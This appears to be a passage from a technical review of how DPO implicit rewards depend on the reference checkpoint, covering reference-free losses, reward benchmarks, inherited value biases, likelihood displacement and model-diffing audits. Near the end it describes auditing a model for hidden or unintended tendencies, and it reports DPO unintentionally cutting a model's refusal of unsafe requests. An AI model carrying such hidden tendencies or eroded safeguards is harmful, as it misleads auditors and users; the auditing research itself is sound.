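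An outsider who assumed the SFT checkpoint was the reference, as it is in many pipelines, would attribute the effects of reinforcement learning to preference training. Benchmark scores give an idea of how large this error could be. On ToxiGen, a toxicity test on which higher scores are better, the smaller model scored 53.8 after SFT, 73.3 after reinforcement learning and 81.9 after DPO. Reinforcement learning therefore produced more than two-thirds of the gain after SFT, even though it rewarded things like correct mathematics and working code.

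Changes from different stages can also partly cancel, as they did in the three-answer example. The larger model's chat answers averaged 367 tokens after SFT, 253 after reinforcement learning and 495 after preference training. Preference training therefore added 242 tokens, but comparing the final model with the SFT checkpoint shows an increase of only 128.

The starting checkpoint also affects how much a preference stage can add. In a side experiment, Xu and colleagues applied online DPO directly to the smaller model's SFT checkpoint, and its score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, rose by 5.9 points. In the main pipeline, where reinforcement learning had already raised the score, online DPO added 3.8. (The side experiment sampled eight answers per prompt instead of twelve.)

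The offline run's trainer divides its beta of 25 by the number of tokens in the answer, so the effective beta for a 250-token answer is 0.1. This division can change the ranking of answers. Suppose a 100-token answer has a log-ratio of 4 and a 400-token answer has a log-ratio of 8. The longer answer has the higher log-ratio, but its reward is only 0.5, while the shorter answer's is 1. An outsider therefore needs to know the form of the loss, as well as the reference and beta, to recover the reward.

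### Losses without a reference

Several methods drop the reference from the loss. *SimPO* (2024) does so because DPO's reward differs from the likelihood that a model uses to generate text. As Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026) set out in *IRPO*, the loss for one pair is

−log σ( (β / |y_w|) log π(y_w | x) − (β / |y_l|) log π(y_l | x) − γ )

where |y| is the number of tokens in an answer and γ is a target for how far the preferred answer's reward should exceed the rejected one's. The reward is beta times the average log-probability per token.

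*Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2024), or CPO, is a method for machine translation that avoids holding a second model in memory. It approximates the DPO loss with a uniform reference, which gives every answer the same probability, and adds a term for imitating the preferred translation. In the form that *Modeling User Preferences with Automatic Metrics* (2024) uses, the loss is

−log σ( β log π(y_w | x) − β log π(y_l | x) ) − λ log π(y_w | x)

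where λ sets the weight of imitation.

*ORPO* (2024) combines SFT and preference training in a single stage. Let p(y) be the geometric mean of an answer's token probabilities. The loss, as *RainbowPO* (2024) gives it, is

−log p(y_w) − λ log σ( log( p(y_w) / (1 − p(y_w)) ) − log( p(y_l) / (1 − p(y_l)) ) )

The first term in ORPO's loss trains the model to imitate the preferred answer, and the second compares the odds of the preferred and rejected answers. ORPO uses odds because a ratio of probabilities would suppress the rejected answers too strongly while the model is still learning the task.

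With all three methods, anyone who has the policy and the settings can compute the quantity that the loss compares between answers. But that quantity doesn't measure what training added. Suppose the preference stage in the three-answer example used SimPO, the answers are equally long, and beta divided by their length is 1. A's SimPO reward is 1.10 higher than B's under the SFT checkpoint but only 0.51 higher under the final model, so preference training more than halved A's lead. Unlike DPO's implicit rewards, which normally start at zero, SimPO's include whatever preferences the model already had, so the starting checkpoint is still needed to separate those from what training changed.

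ORPO does imitation and preference training at the same time, so there is no checkpoint between them. Comparing checkpoints from the run, even with all of them available, measures only the combined effect. Estimating how much preference training contributed would require a second run with imitation alone.

Other methods fall between DPO and these. The method Jang and colleagues propose replaces the reference with an estimate from a discriminator, a network trained to distinguish preferred answers from rejected ones, so recovering the reward requires the discriminator.

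Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*, ignore the reference on pairs where it gives the rejected answer a higher probability than the chosen one. Ordinary DPO can reduce the training weight of such pairs too early. If the rejected answer's log-probability exceeds the chosen answer's by 3 under the reference and by 1 under the current policy, the policy still ranks the pair wrongly, but with beta at 1 the pair's weight has already dropped from 0.5 to 0.12.

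Under their rule, no single reward explains the loss. Suppose the policy and the reference both favour A over B by 2 in log-probability, and beta is 1. If A is labelled better, the loss gives that label a probability of 50 percent. If B is labelled better, the reference drops out and the loss gives that label a probability of 12 percent. Under the Bradley–Terry model the two probabilities should add up to 100 percent, but here they add up to 62 percent.

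### Which reference trains the best model?

Developers choose a reference for the model it will produce, not to make the reward easy to recover. Liu and colleagues tested the choice in 2024 on their two SFT models. When they removed the reference from the DPO loss, their Mistral model scored at most 12.8 on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 16.3 for DPO, and its answers were about twice as long. DPO with a well-chosen beta also beat ORPO, which scored 14.7 in a comparable setting. An earlier comparison had favored ORPO, but its DPO model used a beta of 0.1, ten times the best value Liu and colleagues found.

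They also tried stronger models as the reference, with these best scores:

| Model in training | Before DPO | Itself as reference | Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 as reference | Llama 3 70B Instruct as reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B SFT | 7.6 | 16.3 | 20.3 | 15.4 |
| Tulu 2 7B | 8.5 | 10.5 | 7.9 | 11.2 |

A stronger reference helped only when it was related to the model in training. Both Mistral models came from the same base model, and Tulu 2 came from Llama 2, an earlier member of the Llama family. This explanation is tentative because it is based on only two models.

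In these runs the reference was not the starting checkpoint, so an outsider would need the reference to compute the reward used in the loss and the starting checkpoint to see what training changed. Some answers already have higher implicit rewards than others before the first DPO update, because the policy starts out different from the reference.

Later results don't settle whether to keep the reference. Yuan and colleagues found that even a reference trained with SimPO favoured the rejected answer in about 45 percent of the pairs in a standard dataset, which limits how much a better reference can help. In Jang and colleagues' comparison on Llama 3 8B Instruct, SimPO scored 43.5 and DPO 39.0 on length-corrected AlpacaEval 2, while CPO and ORPO scored 28.1 and 27.0. An outsider therefore can't safely infer a model's reference from which method performs best.

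In *Explicit Preference Optimization*, Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025) call a policy ideal if it gives answers in proportion to people's preferences. They prove, under mild assumptions, that if training with DPO or any of a broad family of related losses and a fixed reference improves the policy on prompts where the reference was poor, it must make the policy worse on prompts where the reference was already ideal. Suppose 75 percent of people prefer A to B, and the reference already answers A 75 percent of the time and B 25 percent. With beta at 1, DPO fits a reward difference of 1.1 and pushes A to 90 percent. So an implicit reward that favours A doesn't show that the reference gave A too little probability.

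## How wrong is the measured reward when the reference is missing or mistaken?

Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*, scored DPO models with and without their reference checkpoints. Their benchmark, RewardBench, has nearly 3,000 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. A model gets a pair right if it gives the better answer the higher reward, so guessing earns 50 percent. They used the log-ratio as the reward when the reference was included (beta doesn't affect the ranking), and the policy's log-probability alone as the reference-free score.

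The table gives six of the models and the average of all fourteen. (The paper's caption mentions ten models, but its table lists fourteen.) The last four columns show how many points the score on each section of the benchmark rose or fell without the reference.

| Model | With reference | Without | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 82.2 | 64.2 | −6.4 | −28.5 | −35.3 | −1.6 |
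| Tulu 2 13B | 78.8 | 62.9 | −10.3 | −19.0 | −36.5 | +2.2 |
| Nous Hermes 2 Mistral 7B | 78.0 | 62.5 | −6.1 | −21.2 | −48.7 | +13.7 |
| Zephyr 7B beta | 75.4 | 64.5 | −9.2 | −16.6 | −18.3 | +0.5 |
| Qwen1.5 7B Chat | 71.3 | 66.8 | +35.8 | −29.9 | −27.9 | +3.9 |
| OLMo 7B Instruct | 69.7 | 60.0 | −6.1 | −13.7 | −25.3 | +6.1 |
| Average of fourteen | 74.5 | 62.9 | −0.3 | −20.8 | −28.3 | +3.2 |

Every model lost between 4.5 and 18.0 points of accuracy, and on average the models lost about half of their lead over guessing. For ten of the fourteen models, accuracy fell most on Safety, where one answer usually refuses and the other complies. Accuracy also fell a lot on Chat Hard, which consists largely of trick questions in which the worse answer often reads well but responds to a slightly different request.

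For most models, accuracy on the Reasoning prompts barely changed without the reference. Most of these prompts pair correct code with buggy code that often differs by only a token or two. A model trained on a lot of code probably assigns the buggy version a lower probability even before preference training, so the reference-free score can get these pairs right without measuring what DPO added.

The averages also understate some of the damage. Qwen1.5 7B Chat had the smallest overall fall, but only because a large gain on Chat offset large losses on Chat Hard and Safety. For a section's score to move 30 points up or down, at least 30 percent of its verdicts must change. If the four sections are weighted equally, dropping the reference reversed at least 24 percent of this model's verdicts, a higher minimum than for any other model. Its rank rose from eleventh of the fourteen models to first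 when the reference was dropped.

The Qwen models may have gained on Chat because their original reference was wrong. On the main leaderboard, the three Qwen1.5 chat models scored only 54 to 62 percent on Chat, the easiest section, while the Tulu 2 models scored above 95. Lambert and colleagues note that some developers, such as those of Qwen and Mixtral, don't make clear whether the reference was a base model or an SFT checkpoint, so whoever scores these models has to guess. A guess can evidently work well, since Mixtral had the highest score in the test despite equally poor documentation. But even a high score wouldn't confirm the guess, because SFT also makes good answers more likely, and a base model used by mistake could therefore give accurate rankings.

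### Is the fall only a length effect?

Lambert and colleagues point out that the reference-free score penalizes length. Suppose a harmless question gets a helpful answer of 200 tokens and a refusal of 10 tokens:

| Answer | Policy | Reference | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful, 200 tokens | −160 | −170 | +10 |
| Refusal, 10 tokens | −12 | −8 | −4 |

The log-ratio is 14 higher for the helpful answer, while the reference-free score is 148 higher for the refusal. The reference assigns long answers low probabilities too, so subtracting its log-probabilities removes most of the effect of length.

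RewardBench has 250 similar prompts that sound dangerous but are harmless. The worse answer is always a full or partial refusal, sometimes just "Sorry, but I can't assist with that." Length could easily change which answer scores higher on these prompts. But they make up about a third of the safety section, so even if all 250 went from right to wrong, the section's score would fall by only 34 points, and four models fell by more than that.

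Length probably explains a good part of the loss on harmless prompts, but it can't explain the whole result. Lambert and colleagues say they designed RewardBench so that the better answer is about as long as the worse one or shorter. On the rest of the benchmark, a bias towards short answers should, if anything, have raised accuracy, but the reference-free scores fell.

Dividing each log-probability by the number of tokens would remove the length penalty. In the example, the helpful answer would then score higher, at −0.8 per token against −1.2. Lambert and colleagues mention normalization but leave reference-free scoring for future work. As with SimPO, the normalized score would still include whatever preferences the model already had.

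*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) controls for length better. For each prompt, they prepared a right and a wrong answer, each in three styles: concise, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting. They compared every version of the right answer with every version of the wrong one, making nine comparisons, so the right and wrong answers had the longer style equally often. A score that only preferred short answers would pick the right answer close to 50 percent of the time.

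The comparison included four DPO models that share a known reference, Tulu 2 13B, and differ in their preference data. It also included an explicit reward model for each dataset.

| Preference data | DPO with reference | Explicit reward model | DPO without reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 62.1 | 60.1 | 54.4 |
| StackExchange | 59.9 | 56.9 | 53.6 |
| Nectar | 58.8 | 54.1 | 44.6 |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | 57.5 | 52.2 | 47.8 |

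With the reference, the DPO models beat the explicit reward models on all four datasets, but without it they lost on all four. Which method appears to learn preferences better therefore depends on whether the reference is available. Two of the reference-free scores are below 50 percent, which a preference for short answers would not produce on this benchmark.

### How the error depends on beta

These benchmarks test whether a reward agrees with other people's labels, often on unfamiliar kinds of prompts. Held-out pairs from the training dataset are a more direct test of the reward that DPO fitted. Liu and colleagues ran this test on Tulu 2 7B at five values of beta in the 2024 study of reference policies discussed earlier. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which each score ranked the better answer first.

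| Beta | Log-ratio | Policy alone |
|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | – | 43.9 |
| 0.1 | 77.3 | 46.2 |
| 0.05 | 77.8 | 48.3 |
| 0.02 | 76.6 | 53.6 |
| 0.01 | 75.8 | 60.5 |
| 0.005 | 75.0 | 68.0 |

With beta at 0.1, the log-ratio ranked the better answer first in 77.3 percent of pairs, while the policy's probability alone did so in 46.2 percent. Before DPO, the SFT checkpoint's probability did so in 43.9 percent, so training raised the accuracy of the reference-free score by only 2.3 percentage points.

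The gap shrinks as beta falls, as it did with their Mistral model. It is only 7 points at a beta of 0.005, where this model degenerated, but still 23 points at 0.02, where its chat score was best. An outsider who doesn't know beta can't easily judge how far to trust a reference-free score.

### Why a wrong reference can be worse than none

Lambert and colleagues also tried a "wrong" reference, a similar but different base model, and found that accuracy fell to about chance. They report this in one sentence, without numbers or model names, so it is much weaker evidence than their table. If it holds generally, a wrong reference is worse than none, since the reference-free scores were still between 60 and 67 percent.

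*Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* (2025) separates DPO's comparison of two answers into a part that depends on the policy and an offset that depends only on the reference. Leaving out beta, the difference in reward is

[ log π(y_w | x) − log π(y_l | x) ] − [ log π_ref(y_w | x) − log π_ref(y_l | x) ]

If the reference is missing, nothing is subtracted from the policy's gap between two responses, and if it is wrong, another model's gap is subtracted. Suppose the policy favours correct code over buggy code by 12 and the true reference favoured it by 9, so training added 3. Without the reference, we get 12, which is four times too large but still ranks the correct code first. If we instead use a different model that favours the correct code by 16, we get −4, which ranks the buggy code first.

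Here, using the wrong reference gives a worse judgment of which answer is better than using no reference, even though its reward is closer to the true value (off by 7 rather than 9). Much of a reference-free score's accuracy comes from general knowledge that any competent model shares, such as what working code looks like. Subtracting a second model's score removes the contribution of that knowledge. This leaves what DPO added, mixed with every other difference between the two models, and most of those differences are unrelated to which answer is better.

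Errors in the measured reward can also be large compared with the effect of preference training. With beta at 0.1, one point of reward equals 10 points of log-probability. Two separately pretrained models would differ by that much over a 300-token answer if they differed by an average of only 0.033 per token.

### Setting the missing reference to 1

When a model's reference is unavailable, Liu, Yao and colleagues assume in RM-Bench that the reference gave every answer a probability of 1. The logarithm of 1 is zero, so only the reference-free score remains.

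This assumes that the reference gives a 500-token answer the same probability as a 5-token one, which is not a neutral choice. If the reference instead picked every token uniformly at random from a vocabulary of 32,000, its log-probability would fall by 10.4 with each token, far faster than a trained policy's, so the log-ratio would strongly favour long answers. Neither reference depends on the prompt, yet they produce opposite preferences about length.

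*Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) still uses this convention in an audit of 26 reward models, which tests whether a model becomes less confident in the right answer after changes that shouldn't matter. Five of the changes affect the prompt, such as adding typos or a stray web link. The other five affect the answers, such as lengthening or translating them.

Two of the 26 are DPO models, Tulu 2 13B and SOLAR 10.7B Instruct. On the chat prompts, Tulu 2 had no significant loss of confidence in any of the ten tests. SOLAR had none in the tests that changed the prompt, but had significant losses in all five that changed the answers. It lost more confidence than any other model when the answers were lengthened (0.77 standard deviations) and when they were restructured in Markdown (0.91).

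A reference-free score could well behave like this, because it depends heavily on answer length, which a typo in the prompt doesn't change. SOLAR was also the only one of the top twenty models on RM-Bench to do better when the wrong answer had the more elaborate style (69.4 percent) than when the right answer did (57.5 percent). Tulu 2 13B, for comparison, scored 37.7 and 86.9 percent. If these evaluations set SOLAR's reference probability to 1, its apparent weakness may come from the scoring rule rather than from what it learned. The results tables don't show which models were scored this way, so an audit that uses this convention should mark them.

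Other audits have used the reference. *Rejected Dialects* (2025) tests 17 reward models for bias against African American Language and scores the DPO models among them by the log-ratio, using RewardBench's code. Without the reference, those scores would probably have mixed bias from preference training with the low probability each model already gave a dialect it had rarely seen.

### Newer models

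The comparisons above with and without a reference all use models from 2023 and 2024, most of them with 13 billion weights or fewer. The loss in accuracy may differ for current models, especially if their developers use other values of beta. It will also depend on the benchmark. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) report in *RewardBench 2* that models score about 20 points lower on their new benchmark than on the original, so there is less accuracy to lose.

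*RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of varied preferences, scores a later DPO model, Tulu 3 8B, against its SFT reference. The model ranked only 55.4 percent of pairs correctly, compared with 70.0 percent for an explicit reward model of the same size. Dropping the reference lowered Tulu 2 13B's score by 16 points, but a fall that large from 55.4 percent would end well below the 50 percent expected from guessing, which would be unlikely unless the rankings became systematically wrong. A small fall in accuracy on this benchmark would therefore not show that the reference had become unimportant, so a new test should also count how many pairs are ranked differently without it.

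Such a test would take little compute. Lambert and colleagues needed about 12 hours on A100 processors for each model. An evaluator who is short of memory can run the policy and the reference one after the other. Olmo 3 would be a good candidate because its SFT and DPO checkpoints are both public.

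## What does the implicit reward leave out even with the right reference?

If a developer publishes the reference checkpoint and beta along with the final model, anyone can compute the reward that DPO fitted, without the errors in the previous section. The log-ratio would still be an imperfect record of the model's preferences. It isolates what preference training added, so it omits whatever the reference already favoured. It can also be highest for text that neither model would write, and its score for an answer may change when only the wording changes.

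### Inherited preferences

The odds that a DPO model gives answer A instead of answer B have two parts:

log( π(A | x) / π(B | x) ) = log( π_ref(A | x) / π_ref(B | x) ) + ( r(x, A) − r(x, B) ) / β

The first term on the right is the inherited preference, which the reference already had. The second is the trained-in preference, and the implicit reward contains only this second term.

Suppose two developers train different models on the same preference pairs, in which labellers chose "Love" and "Freedom" equally often as the greatest thing in the world. One reference model answers "Love" 60 percent of the time and "Freedom" 20 percent, and the other does the reverse. DPO fits a reward difference of zero in both cases, so neither model's odds of saying "Love" over "Freedom" change. The implicit rewards agree, but the first trained model still says "Love" three times as often as "Freedom", and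 the second does the reverse.

The two words come from an experiment on explicit reward models. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten models each score every token in their vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" That meant about 128,000 tokens for models built on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Gemma 2. A Gemma-based model scored variants of "Love" highest, while a Llama-based model from the same developer, trained on the same preference data, scored variants of "Freedom" highest.

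Christian and colleagues tested whether this difference was general in their 2026 study of inherited value biases. They used the same ten reward models, six built on Llama and four on Gemma, and 54 versions of the question, half about the best thing and half about the worst. They took the answers from a dictionary that psychologists use to measure two broad kinds of value. "Agency" covers individual goals, with words like "success" and "capability", and "communion" covers relationships, with words like "love" and "friends".

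On questions about the best thing, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. Both differences reversed on questions about the worst thing, as expected if the scores reflect values and not just a preference for certain words. The effects were medium-sized (0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations). Communion words still outnumbered agency words among the ten highest-scoring tokens in both families. The Gemma-based models averaged five communion words and no agency words, while the Llama-based models averaged 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words.

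The same split appeared in the language models' own log-probabilities. Christian and colleagues found it between Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, in both the chat and pretrained versions. At least part of the split therefore existed before these models were trained to be assistants.

To test whether more preference data could remove an inherited bias, the team trained its own reward models from the two chat models, using identical data and settings. On about 77,000 pairs, the gap between the Llama and Gemma reward models narrowed only during the first third of training. More data helped in a second set of runs, which used between 13,000 and 106,000 pairs from another dataset. The researchers estimate that mitigating the difference takes roughly 100,000 pairs or more.

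A third reward model, built on Qwen, still differed from the other two after 100,000 pairs. Another team's Llama and Gemma reward models still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 pairs, but their training included a term to preserve the original model's ability to generate text, and that term may also have preserved the bias.

These training runs used explicit reward models, and the result doesn't carry over directly to DPO. An explicit reward model computes its score from the internal representations of the language model it was initialized from, so the score can contain that model's biases. DPO's implicit reward starts at zero, which keeps the starting model's bias out of the score, but the policy still has that bias and its outputs will reflect it.

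Preference training can also pass on a preference that the reward model inherited from its base model. If a developer uses a Gemma-based reward model to train a Llama policy, the policy may learn Gemma's leaning towards communion. This change would correctly appear in the log-ratio as a result of preference training, even though no labeller asked for it.

Having the reference helps with inherited preferences, because an outsider can score the reference directly. But raw probabilities also reflect how common a word is. When Christian and colleagues scored fine-tuned models this way in 2025, tokens like "The" and "A" ranked near the top. For preferences that come from pretraining, there is no earlier language model to subtract. Comparing two model families, as the 2026 study did, shows only how the two differ.

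### Tokens that neither model would write

A log-ratio measures proportional change, so a token can have an enormous log-ratio while remaining almost impossible. Christian and colleagues ran into this problem when they treated the difference between Gemma and Llama as an implicit reward. Their solution was to multiply each token's log-ratio by its average probability under the two models. If p is the token's probability under the first model and q its probability under the second, the mixture-weighted score is

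½ (p + q) × (log q − log p)

The table gives the score for three tokens with invented probabilities.

| Token | First model | Second model | Log-ratio | Mixture-weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Freedom" | 0.10 | 0.40 | 1.39 | 0.35 |
| "Love" | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.10 | −0.44 |
| Stray piece of code | 10⁻¹² | 10⁻⁸ | 9.21 | 0.00000005 |

The piece of code has the highest log-ratio by a wide margin. In a sense this ranking is correct, because a reward that turned the first model into the second would have to score the code this highly. But the two models would produce it rarely, if at all, in a hundred million answers between them, and its weighted score is close to zero.

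To check the score, Christian and colleagues trained Gemma 2 2B to answer questions about the greatest thing with one of ten authority words, such as "obedience", "hierarchy" and "duty". They then compared the trained model with the original on nine held-out prompts, using eight candidate scores, and counted how many of the ten words each score ranked in its top ten. When the prompt format matched the one used in training, four of the scores, including the mixture-weighted one, ranked all ten words in the top ten, but the plain log-ratio did not.

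With a different format, the mixture-weighted score tied for best with a score weighted only by the second model's probability. The researchers chose the mixture because swapping the two models exactly reverses its ranking, while swapping them in the other score can produce an unrelated ranking. The test was easy, though, because training made 50 passes over 360 examples and left a model that always answered with one of ten known words. A mild preference spread over thousands of phrasings would be much harder to find.

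They then used the score to compare three Gemma 2 chat models with seven Llama 3 chat models, ranging from 1 to 70 billion weights. In all 21 comparisons, the implicit reward that would turn Gemma into Llama gave "Freedom" a higher score than "Love". The gap generally grew with model size, so it doesn't seem to be limited to small models. Between the two smallest models they examined in detail, "Freedom" had the highest score of more than 85,000 tokens, at 0.50, while "Love" scored −0.39. Only the double asterisk that marks bold text scored lower, so the score evidently reflects formatting habits as well as values.

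Weighting makes rare but serious behaviour harder to find. If preference training raises the probability of a dangerous answer from one in a billion to one in 100,000, the log-ratio is 9.2 but the weighted score is only 0.00005. A service that handles ten million such prompts a day would still give the answer about 100 times a day. Weighting also works poorly for long answers, because any particular answer of a few hundred tokens has a negligible probability under both models. For an audit, it makes sense to rank single tokens by weighted score and to examine a separate list of unlikely but harmful answers by log-ratio.

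### The same answer in other words

An auditor usually wants to know how a reward treats answers that were not in the training data. Explicit reward models often judge such answers more accurately than implicit rewards do. In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) trained both kinds of reward on each of three preference datasets, starting from Mistral 7B and the first-generation Gemma 2B and Gemma 7B. They tested each reward on held-out pairs from its own dataset and on five other datasets, and repeated every experiment three times.

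On held-out pairs from the same dataset, the two kinds of reward did about equally well, with the explicit one ahead in 52 percent of experiments. On the other datasets, the explicit reward was ahead in more than 90 percent, and the implicit reward's accuracy was 3 points lower on average and 7 at worst. Some individual datasets were exceptions. For example, when Gemma 2B trained on conversations from Chatbot Arena, its implicit reward did about one point better than the explicit reward on two of the five other datasets.

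The difference also affected further training. Lin and colleagues took a Gemma 2B model that scored 10.1 on AlpacaEval after DPO and trained it for two more rounds on newly labelled answers. Using the explicit reward model to pick the better and worse answers raised the score to 13.9, while using the implicit reward raised it to only 11.1.

*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation. An explicit reward model scores an answer from the network's internal representation of the whole text, which tends to be similar for answers with similar meanings. An implicit reward instead adds up changes in the probabilities of particular tokens. Because different phrasings of an answer compete for probability, training that makes "I agree" more likely can make "That's my view too" less likely.

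The researchers tested this with prompts that asked whether the model agreed with a statement. They wrote four answers that agreed and four that disagreed, and trained four small models to prefer the ones that agreed. The explicit and implicit rewards both ranked the original answers perfectly. On paraphrases of those answers, the explicit rewards were still perfect, but the implicit rewards were right only about 2 percent of the time. A reward that had learned nothing about the paraphrases would have scored 50 percent, so training had taught these models to rank them backwards.

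The effect was smaller with ordinary training data. The researchers trained six models, with 1 to 8 billion weights, on two datasets. The table gives the average accuracy of each kind of reward, in percent. "Reworded" covers paraphrases and translations for the chat data and a second set of problems for the mathematics data.

| Training data | Test | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Same dataset | 75.2 | 64.6 |
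| Chat | Reworded | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| Chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1 | 72.0 |
| Mathematics | Same dataset | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| Mathematics | Reworded | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5 | 51.7 |

The implicit rewards did worse on reworded answers in both cases, but after training on chat they did ten points better on mathematics and code. Lin and colleagues found the opposite on RewardBench's reasoning section, where their explicit Gemma 2B reward, trained on the same chat dataset, scored 83 percent and the implicit reward scored 72 percent. The RM-Bench results, however, favoured implicit rewards when the reference was available. The weakness on reworded answers is explained by a clear mechanism and supported by a direct test, but the evidence on unfamiliar subjects is mixed, and the results may depend on the models and training settings.

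Razin and colleagues also tested other explanations for the gap between implicit and explicit rewards. One was that an implicit reward has to learn to write good answers as well as recognize them. They trained models to tell whether a route through a network of points visits every point once and returns to the start. Such a route is much easier to check than to find. The implicit rewards were right 99.3 percent of the time on new networks, although the models couldn't produce a single correct route. Training without a reference didn't close the gap either, so subtracting the reference doesn't cause it.

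Implicit rewards can mislead auditors, who tend to write test answers in their own words. Suppose a company trains its model to decline requests for medical diagnoses, and all the preferred answers begin with "I'm not able to". An auditor's refusal that begins "Please see a doctor" may get a low implicit reward. Training did make the model less likely to use those words, but the auditor would be wrong to conclude that it discouraged refusals. Scoring several phrasings, including some that the final model wrote, would make this mistake less likely.

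An explicit reward model isn't a reliable standard to check against, however, so when it disagrees with an implicit reward, either could be wrong. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five explicit reward models, including the top-ranked model on RewardBench 2. Adding a phrase like "I'm not entirely sure" to correct answers lowered the models' accuracy by an average of 22.6 percent. Several newer models also penalized length so heavily that they sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a longer correct one.

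### When the preferred answer becomes less likely

DPO's loss depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios, so it can fall even if both answers become less probable. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call a fall in the probability of preferred answers "likelihood displacement". They produced it by training on just one prompt with two one-word answers.

When they trained OLMo 1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as little as 0.01, averaged over ten runs. Some of the lost probability went to "Yes". Suppose "Never" started at 0.10 and "Yes" at 0.05, with the following result:

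| Answer | Before | After | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | 0.85 | 0.01 | −4.4 |
| Never | 0.10 | 0.0001 | −6.9 |
| Yes | 0.05 | 0.9899 | +3.0 |

The log-ratio of "No" is 2.5 higher than that of "Never", so the implicit reward ranks the training pair correctly, but the model almost always says "Yes". An auditor who scored only the two answers in the pair would think training had worked. Scoring "Yes" as well would reveal the problem.

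A simplified calculation shows how this can happen. A language model represents the text so far as a list of numbers, and each possible next token as another list. The better the two lists match, the more probable the token. Suppose each list has just one number, and a word's number measures how negative it is, with "No" at 1, "Never" at 2 and "Yes" at −1. Training on the pair moves the model's representation of the text towards "No" and away from "Never", a change of 1 − 2 = −1. Each word's score changes by −1 times its number. The score of "No" falls by 1 and that of "Never" by 2, so the gap between them widens as intended, but the score of "Yes", which has the opposite meaning, rises by 1.

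Real models use thousands of numbers, but the same thing happens when two answers have similar representations, because most of what they share cancels out. The result can be harmless, as when Llama 3 8B learned to prefer "Yes" to "No". The probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but much of the lost probability went to variants such as lowercase "yes". The result was more serious when Razin and colleagues used DPO to train Llama 3 8B Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, because its refusal rate fell from 74.4 to 33.4 percent. Removing the pairs with the most similar answers largely prevented this drop.

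*DPO-Shift* (2025) compared models before and after DPO and found that the probabilities of both preferred and rejected answers fell sharply on held-out pairs, as well as on training data. Much of the fall may come from a few tokens. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) traces a significant part of it to outlier tokens whose probability drops steeply, and reduces the fall by adding a regularization term to the loss. An auditor should therefore check the log-ratio token by token, since a single outlier can outweigh the rest of an answer.

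Developers may also replace the KL penalty to keep preferred answers from losing probability. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) derives a condition that any replacement must meet and proposes a loss that reduces the problem in practice. Changing the penalty generally changes how the implicit reward is calculated from the two models' probabilities.

### Preferences the model can't fit

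The derivation of the implicit reward assumes that training can give every answer any probability. A real network has far fewer weights than there are possible answers, so changing the probability of one answer also changes others. Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, prove that DPO then finds the closest reward the model can express, and that the result depends on how often each pair of answers appears in the data.

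In their example, labellers value answers A, B and C at 2, 3 and 1. The model starts by giving each a probability of one third and has only one adjustable number, θ. The probabilities are proportional to e^θ for A, e^−θ for B and 1 for C, so the model can't raise A without lowering B. If nearly all the pairs compare A with C, DPO sets θ to match the one-point difference between them. With beta at 1, A rises to 67 percent, C falls to 24 percent and B falls to 9 percent. B's implicit reward is now two points below A's, although the labellers value B one point above A.

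Collecting more pairs in the same proportions wouldn't help, but comparing A with B more often would. A model with one adjustable number is an extreme case, and we can't infer from this example how often such reversals happen in models with billions of weights. Gopalan and colleagues propose a fix that adds an adjustable number to the reward of each training answer. It improved accuracy on held-out preferences in their tests, but it makes the log-ratio only part of the reward that training fitted.

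The log-ratio in the example still accurately shows that training made B less likely relative to A, which nobody could have learned from the labels. An outsider needs the preference data to find out what the labellers wanted, and the final probabilities, 67 percent for A and 9 percent for B, to predict which answer the model will give.

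## What do auditors lose when the reference is withheld?

An implicit reward can only score existing answers. An auditor who suspects that a model has a hidden or unintended tendency often doesn't know which answers to score or which prompts would bring the tendency out, and has to guess if only the final model is available. Having the reference checkpoint too lets the auditor run both models on ordinary text and look for differences between them, a method researchers call model diffing.

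### Which tokens did training make more likely?

Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, do this with nothing but logits, the raw scores that a model gives to every possible next token before turning them into probabilities. By default they take 1,000 passages of web text and use the first 30 tokens of each, which gives 30,000 positions. At each position, they subtract the reference's logit for every token in the vocabulary from the final model's:

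Δ(v | x) = ℓ_final(v | x) − ℓ_ref(v | x)

Here x is the text so far and v is a possible next token. The method keeps the 100 tokens with the largest increases at each position and counts how often each token appears in the 30,000 lists. The 100 most frequent tokens go to an investigating agent (GPT-5), which forms a hypothesis about what the model learned and tests it by questioning both models.

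A log-probability is a logit minus a constant that is the same for every token at that position. Subtracting logits therefore ranks the tokens at each position in the same order as their log-ratios, so Diff Mining in effect looks for tokens with a high implicit reward. As the previous section explained, the token with the highest log-ratio can be one that neither model would generate. Counting over thousands of positions removes many of these tokens, because a token must rank high at many positions to reach the final list. Some still remain. For a model that had learned a preference for cats, the top twenty included "kitten" and "furry" but also ".CompareTag", a code fragment.

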